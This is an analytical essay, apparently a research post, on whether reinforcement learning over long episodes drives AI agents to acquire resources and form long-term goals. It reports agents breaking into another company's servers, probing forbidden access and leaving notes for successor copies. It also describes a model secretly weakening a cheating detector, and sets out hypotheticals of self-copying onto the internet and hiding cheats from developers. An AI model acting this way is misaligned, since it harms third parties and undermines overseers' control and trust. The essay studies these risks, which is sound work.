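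The evidence does not show that long tasks caused this behavior. Setting the time on a post is a small job, and a model could learn the same habit in a ten-minute episode if the grader rewarded working around a missing function. A model could also learn persistence on many hour-long tasks and then apply it for days. OpenAI says it trained the research model to be persistent, so training plausibly contributed, but persistence within a task is different from acquiring resources early to use them much later.

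OpenAI's July account does not state the rewarded horizon. It describes agents whose actions may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks", but that is a running time, even if it may suggest something about the length of training. The METR and Redwood investigators could not determine the horizon either, because their agreed scope excluded the causes in training and OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained and used the research model. According to The Decoder, METR wants inquiries into such incidents to ask whether specific reinforcement learning runs reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI's review partly answers that question for the Hugging Face agents. To find out whether the horizon mattered, someone would have to sort the episodes from the same run by length, exclude the broken tasks, and check whether probing grew faster in the long ones.

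## Training on tasks of days or weeks

OpenAI's reports on its long-running agents do not specify the length of time over which training rewarded the agents. Rohin Shah, who heads work on AI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, gave a rough figure for the field on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026. He said developers will not run reinforcement learning over attempts that last a year, but perhaps over "a week or a month at most".

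Shah was guessing what developers will do, and he stressed that he was not speaking for Google DeepMind. A condensed version of his remark has since circulated. It gives the limit as a week and is in the present tense. At least one reader compared that version with OpenAI's statement that its models may act for days or even weeks, and wondered whether OpenAI already trains on episodes longer than a week. It may, but the fact that an agent can run for weeks is poor evidence that its training rewarded results weeks away.

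### Running for hours before any reward

*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent of the same name was trained to reproduce machine-learning research. The agent reads a paper and writes code to replicate the work, and another model scores the code against a list of requirements.

Before reinforcement learning began, KLong learned by imitating thousands of attempts by a stronger model. This raised its average running time on the test tasks from 1.5 to 8.9 hours, and its average number of turns from 115 to 733. The rewarded horizon at this stage was in effect a single token, as in pretraining.

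A complete attempt can take more than 12 hours, which Liu and colleagues say makes reinforcement learning on whole attempts infeasible. They instead trained KLong in three stages, stopping each attempt after two hours in the first stage, four in the second and six in the third. Its average score rose from 55.9 before this training to 57.3, 58.7 and 62.6 after the three stages. The longer limits may have caused the improvement, but so may the additional training in each stage.

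Suppose KLong could spend an hour and a half on preparation that made it 50% faster afterwards. The break-even horizon would be 4.5 hours. If the score rose in proportion to the work done, preparing would lower the score by 63% under the two-hour limit and by 6% under the four-hour limit, but raise it by 13% under the six-hour limit and by 31% in a full 12-hour attempt. The first two stages of training would therefore discourage the preparation, even though it helps with the complete task.

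Six hours may also overstate how far ahead an action's effects could count toward its reward. The attempts are too long for the model's context window, so the researchers split each one into overlapping pieces, and their formula gives each piece its own reward. If the judge scores the code as it stands when a piece ends, work in an early piece earns no reward for making a later piece easier.

METR's time horizons measure how long tasks take humans, so they do not show how long training episodes are either. In May 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

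### What can pay off within a month

The supporter of MONA who doubted that long schemes would be worthwhile gave a general reason. He argued that every reward depends on what an agent did over some limited period, of length T, so training should make the agent want power only insofar as power helps it get reward within T. He considered T small at present and asked MONA's critic whether he was assuming that T would grow a great deal.

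The critic imagines a model that secretly copies itself onto the internet, where the copy gathers money and computing power. The copy could then help the original with almost any task, for example by running extra experiments for a scientific paper or hiring people to write it. He argues that this would raise the original's score whatever the reward measured.

Each step takes time, however. Suppose, with invented figures, that the copy needs two days to establish itself, ten to earn useful sums and three to turn the money into help, which makes 15 days in total. The scheme can't raise any score in a week-long episode, however powerful the copy eventually becomes. In a 30-day episode it could, but only if the model started in the first half. T is the most time an agent can have to benefit from an opportunity, and one that comes up on day 20 leaves only ten days. If opportunities arise at random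 moments in the 30 days, half of them come too late for the scheme.

Carlsmith considers training a model on episodes that last a month. An action on the first day would then earn credit for its consequences a month later, and a model that ignored those consequences would lose reward. A model that cared only about its reward would have reason to join an attempt to seize control of the reward process if the attempt would succeed within the month. He contrasts this with a horizon of a trillion years. No training process can penalise a model for neglecting distant galaxies in the far future, and a model that gave up reward this month for their sake would do worse in training.

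This argument applies equally to five-minute and month-long episodes, but Carlsmith still suspects that longer ones make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely. A model trained over a month gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them. If it ever acquired a long-term goal, it would already have many of the habits needed to pursue it. He also has a vaguer intuition that a model used to caring about a whole month might start caring about the indefinite future, though he admits he can't justify it.

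### Short episodes graded on predictions

The time bound works differently when a grader rewards what it expects to happen later. A company that wants an agent to maximise profit over a year can't easily train it on many real year-long attempts. Carlsmith suggests that developers could instead use short episodes and reward actions that seem likely to produce the long-term results they want. MONA applies the same kind of judgement to single steps.

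Suppose an agent running a shop can buy a $3,000 machine that saves $20 a day. It buys the machine on the first day, and the score ignores the machine's resale value.

| Training | What the score counts | Effect of the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Week-long episodes | Profit during the week | −$2,860 |
| Month-long episodes | Profit during the month | −$2,400 |
| One-day episodes with a forecast | Predicted profit over the year | +$4,300 |

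The machine takes 150 days to pay for itself, so training on real profits over a month would teach the agent not to buy it. Training on one-day episodes could teach the agent to buy it if the reward were based entirely on forecast savings, since no one would have to wait for the real ones. But if the machine saved only $5 a day, the agent would still be rewarded for a purchase that loses money. It could therefore learn to acquire things that look useful to the grader.

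For the same reason, a developer can't be sure which goal this training produces. The agent may come to care about long-term profit, or only about the grader's opinion. Carlsmith thinks an agent would gain little from studying a grader who is accurate enough and hard to manipulate. The agent could do as well by working for long-term profit directly, like an employee whose manager reliably recognises good work.

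But forecasts are usually less exact than results. In Carlsmith's example, the overseers can tell that an agent's plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but they can't tell whether it will also harm others. Training could then reward harmful ways of building the company as much as harmless ones. This makes it easier to accidentally instil a dangerous long-term goal, even though every episode is short.

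So T limits an agent's incentives only when the reward depends on what has actually happened. A developer could reward plans that take years to produce results and still truthfully report that none of its training episodes lasted more than a day. Simulating a year in a short episode can also train an agent to plan further ahead than the clock time suggests, but in that case the agent experiences the simulated consequences.

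### Reward within the episode or lasting power

Shah's prediction assumes that training rewards actual results. He told 80,000 Hours that he expects a model trained on week-long tasks to learn to use any chance to raise its score by the end of the week, including by cheating. He considers this very different from an ambitious goal that would lead a model to take over the world. Shah thinks training a model to deceive people on short tasks could plausibly lead it to deceive them in pursuit of long-term goals, but he doesn't think this should be the default expectation.

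The Hugging Face incident fits much of this prediction, since the agents were mostly trying to pass a test and there is no record of them planning to keep anything afterwards. But they broke into another company's servers, so a goal that ends with the episode can still lead to extensive unauthorised acquisition. Shah's argument gives a reason to expect that agents won't keep what they take, but it doesn't imply any limit on how much they take before the episode ends.

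Some of those agents also left notes that mainly helped agents whose runs would continue after their own. They may have picked up this habit while training with an official collaboration tool. Or the model may not regard a single episode as the whole of its existence. Much of the text it learned from refers to an AI by its model name, as one character, and developers often train a consistent personality across all copies. If such a model cared about reward, it might care about every copy's reward, not just its own current score.

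How strongly training would correct this depends on whether episodes affect one another. Suppose a developer asks a model to report honestly on how it behaved in an earlier episode. A model that wants future copies to do well might hide a successful cheat so that the developer doesn't fix the weakness it exploited. It would lose reward on the report, so training would discourage the concealment. When episodes are completely separate, caring about other copies rarely changes what the model does, so it rarely reduces reward and can survive training. Researchers who have compared the possible kinds of reward-seeking model tentatively give a 55% chance to ones that care only about the current episode and 45% to ones that also care about reward in other episodes.

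Even on-episode reward seekers might change after training. A small shift from seeking reward in the current episode to seeking reward in general makes almost no difference to behaviour within that episode, so a model would have little reason to resist it. A model that leaves notes for its successors could pass the shift on to them. These arguments are speculative and have little evidence behind them. In one published example, researchers trained a model to cheat, and it secretly weakened a classifier meant to detect cheating, although nobody would apply that classifier to the model's own episode. But the researchers had deliberately built the model to misbehave.

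The critic of MONA has a different objection to the time-bound argument. He says people make plans that will take decades and judge them by whether the imagined results seem good. They don't need to have experienced rewards over such a long period to do this. For example, his ten-year-old son has a 30-year career plan.

The critic limits this claim to AI that learns and plans much as a human brain does, which nobody has built, and excludes current language models trained on checkable answers. Within those limits, the example clearly shows that an agent can plan further ahead than the period over which it was rewarded. It is weaker evidence about what causes a long-term goal, because the boy has also heard about careers from other people. A language model has read about such plans too, so it could pick up the idea of a long-term goal from pretraining. In that case, training on week-long tasks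 would not create the goal and might not remove it.

Shah also says that most instrumental goals are sensible for good and bad aims alike, so well-aligned models will pursue them too. This makes his prediction harder to test. An agent that arranges a year's supply of stock during a week-long task might be seeking lasting influence, or it might be looking after its employer's interests. To tell the difference, researchers would have to see what it does when the employer no longer wants the stock.

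### One score for thousands of actions

Even if a resource improves the score within the episode, training still has to credit the action that obtained the resource. On a task lasting days, an agent might take thousands of actions and receive one score. GRPO, a widely used method that compares each attempt's score with the average for its group, gives the same credit to every action in an attempt. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026), this can reinforce ineffective actions and make training on long interactions unstable.

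Suppose eight agents attempt a hard task and one passes. One of the eight also collects a password that it never uses. If the password makes no difference to success, there is a one-in-eight chance that the agent that collected it passed. If it did, collecting the password gets an advantage of about +2.6, and otherwise about −0.4. Weighted by probability, these average to zero, so over many groups the useless habit would gain nothing.

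Training on long tasks provides few groups of attempts. The 1,000 agent-hours in the worked example are enough for only about six week-long attempts, less than one group of eight. Long attempts also have room for more detours. If 20 useless habits each appear in one of eight attempts, independently of one another, there is a 93% chance that at least one will occur in the single successful attempt and receive full credit. Some pointless acquisition will therefore become more likely by luck, even though training does not consistently favour it.

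The effect of a useful acquisition is also hard to distinguish from noise. Suppose a faster server raises an agent's chance of passing from 50% to 55%. For the difference to be twice its typical random error, a developer would need about 800 attempts with the server and 800 without. If the server instead raised the chance to 70%, about 50 of each would be enough. Training updates contain the same noise, even though the training algorithm doesn't run a statistical test. Agents trained on long tasks should therefore learn to make acquisitions that often decide the result much sooner than they learn to make ones that help a little.

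Part of the noise comes from the average that GRPO uses for comparison. Jiang and colleagues explain that this average is fixed for the whole attempt, although the agent's chance of success changes as it works. After a successful search, for example, the agent is much more likely to find the answer, so anything it does next tends to receive positive credit, including a pointless attempt to gain wider access. This would cancel out if the agent reached the same situation often enough, because sensible actions there would receive the same extra credit. But in a long task written in ordinary language, exactly the same situation hardly ever comes up twice.

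Jiang and colleagues found that GRPO became less stable as they allowed more turns, and its rewards sometimes collapsed. PPO, which learns to estimate the reward the agent can still expect as it works, was steadier but slower. Their method converts each action and its context into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then gives more credit to actions that resemble those in successful attempts. With a seven-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on seven sets of search questions from 39.5 to about 44, and success in a crafting game from 87% to 93%. Results also varied much less from run to run with the version that used a fixed collection of past successes.

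This method would probably give little credit to a useless purchase that is equally common in successes and failures, but it could credit a useless purchase that is more common in successes. If capable agents tend to rent extra machines and also tend to pass, renting machines will resemble successful behaviour whether or not the machines helped. An agent could even get some credit for renting them in an attempt that fails.

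#### Why learning slows down

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, calculate how quickly a single final reward loses its value as a guide. Suppose a task has n intermediate results, and the agent reaches each with probability p once it has the results that this one depends on. The strength of the learning signal relative to the noise is then proportional to

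p^(n/2).

Averaging over more attempts reduces noise only by the square root of their number. Keeping the signal equally clear therefore requires the number of attempts to grow in proportion to 1/p^n. If p is 0.9, going from 10 intermediate results to 24 takes about four times as many attempts, and going from 10 to 100 takes about 13,000 times as many.

The length n is the number of dependent results in a task, not the hours it takes. A proof that a model writes in ten minutes may contain more dependent results than an afternoon spent waiting for an experiment. A week-long task will be as hard to learn from as the formula implies only if it contains many separate points of failure. Week-long tasks probably do contain many, but Fu and colleagues tested much shorter tasks.

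In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion using chains of school maths problems. The answer to each problem supplies a number for the next, and only the last answer earns a reward. The model they used solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved about 68.5% of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1%. Keeping track of earlier results is apparently a separate skill from solving individual problems. An agent needs the same kind of skill to remember where it put a password and use it two days later.

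Training only on chains of five problems did not help, because the model succeeded too rarely to learn much. Its accuracy at that length fell from 3.57% to 1.49%. When training began with single problems and added one at a time, accuracy on five-problem chains rose to 9.82%. In a simplified mathematical model, the number of attempts needed for a useful update provably grows exponentially with length when training starts at full length. With a gradual schedule, it grows only in proportion to length, provided the model masters each stage before moving on.

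A gradual schedule therefore makes it easier to learn from rewards at the end of a long task, including rewards for resources that the agent acquired early. The skills may also carry over to longer tasks than those in training. The h1 model never trained on chains of more than five problems, yet its accuracy on chains of six rose from zero to 3.5%. Shah's prediction depends on whether goals also carry over to longer tasks.

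### Rewards for partial progress

Developers can also reward an agent before it finishes a task. Fu and colleagues' method lists the intermediate results in a reference solution and has another model check which ones the agent has reached. Each segment of an attempt earns a reward for the results it adds. Fu and colleagues compared this method with a single final reward on generated maths problems of three lengths.

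| Length of problem | Before training | Final reward only | Segment rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.4% | 68.4% | 65.2% |
| 16 | 5.6% | 8.4% | 41.5% |
| 24 | 5.6% | 9.1% | 19.1% |

Segment rewards did slightly worse than the final reward on the short problems but produced about twice the success rate on the longest ones. Even with segment rewards, four out of five attempts at the longest problems failed.

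The effect of segment rewards on resource acquisition would depend on which milestones earn credit. Suppose an agent working on a week-long experiment gets credit only for finished measurements, and each segment earns only its own reward. Setting up a server on Monday then earns nothing for making Friday's measurements faster, because the agent is rewarded only for what it achieves within each segment. If "server running" is also a milestone, the agent earns credit for the server on Monday, whether or not it ever uses it. OpenAI Five's points for gold likewise rewarded acquiring a resource, regardless of its later use.

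Rewarding a milestone can make training favour acquiring a resource even when the episode is shorter than the break-even horizon. In a 24-hour episode, the agent in the worked example completes 16 units of work with the cluster and 24 without it. If having the cluster running earned a reward worth more than eight units of work, training would favour obtaining it even though the agent would complete less work.

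Fu and colleagues point out that if training simply adds up rewards for milestones, an attempt that reaches many of them but never solves the task can score higher than one that solves it by another route. They therefore give an attempt credit for every milestone as soon as it reaches the final goal. An agent that finishes without the cluster would then score as much as one that obtained it along the way. They prove that the best policies under this reward are the same as under a final reward alone, as long as some policy reaches the goal almost every time.

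That condition fails when the time limit is too short for the agent to finish. All the available reward then comes from partial progress, so the best policy is to reach as many milestones as possible. If most of the early milestones consist of obtaining machines, data and passwords, a short limit will encourage the agent to gather them, which is the opposite of a short episode's usual effect.

An experiment on very hard maths problems suggests that such rewards can make a model more patient. A model limited to about 8,000 tokens learned to guess an answer and stop early. Another, limited to about 4,000, had no chance of finishing at first, so it learned only from intermediate results. When both models later had 16,000 tokens, the one trained with the shorter limit did better. Fu and colleagues suspect the pressure to finish caused the early guessing. The problems offered no outside resources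 to gather, but the result shows that a shorter training limit need not make a model neglect preparation.

Liu and colleagues' list of requirements for reproducing a paper also gives partial credit, but it scores the code an agent writes, not the equipment it gathers. For long tasks, the wording of such a list may influence whether an agent acquires resources more than the length of the episode does. For example, a developer can reward "the experiment ran correctly on approved machines" or "the agent had enough machines to run the experiment", and only the second rewards having the machines regardless of how the agent got them.

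### How the pressure compares with pretraining

The critic who replied to Hubinger thought it would take a lot of selection to overcome the decent behaviour a model learns in pretraining, because developers also train models on written principles and monitor their reasoning. Models from one generation can help supervise the next. Hubinger thinks monitoring may be useful, but warns that developers who detect a bad disposition may not be able to remove it.

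Final rewards provide little information, as a rough calculation shows. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit. If 10,000 agents worked on week-long tasks for a year, their 520,000 attempts would yield no more than 65 kilobytes, vastly less than pretraining draws on. Everything the agents learned from this training, from debugging to note-taking, would have to come from that information.

Even so, 65 kilobytes is far more than the few kilobytes that researchers estimated would make a model try hard and exploit what it knows. The noise in long training and the rarity of unauthorised behaviour are more serious obstacles.

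KLong's results partly support the critic. Training KLong to imitate another model raised its average score by 17.3 points and made its attempts much longer, while reinforcement learning added another 6.7 points. Most of the measured change therefore came from imitation. If the other model had routinely collected extra credentials, KLong could have learned to do the same without being rewarded for it. However, the scores measure ability, so they can't show how reinforcement learning changed KLong's willingness to break rules.

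Motwani and colleagues found evidence in the other direction. They gave their original and trained models up to 128 attempts at chains of six to eight problems. The original model did not catch up with enough attempts, as it should have if training had only made existing solutions more frequent. This suggests that reinforcement learning taught the model new ways to combine steps. The gain required a gradual training schedule, and ordinary training on single problems did not produce it. OpenAI found an increase in forbidden probing in one of its own training runs, which is closer to the behaviour in question.

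The critic's argument also relies on the good behaviour of current models, which Hubinger acknowledges. Shah is more optimistic than Hubinger but gives this evidence little weight. His main worries concern future models whose reasoning people can't follow or check, and he thinks current models aren't capable enough to test those worries.

Human writing is full of people who save money, hire help, rent equipment and ask for access before starting a large job. A model pretrained to imitate them will already try permitted acquisitions fairly often, so training on long tasks has plenty of examples to reinforce when they help. Decent people rarely steal passwords, and a model that imitates them will rarely do so either, so the critic's doubt is much more convincing for theft than for borrowing or buying. The doubt is weaker if training on shorter tasks has already made unauthorised access common,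 as OpenAI's review suggests can happen, because training on long tasks then starts with a model that already has the habit.
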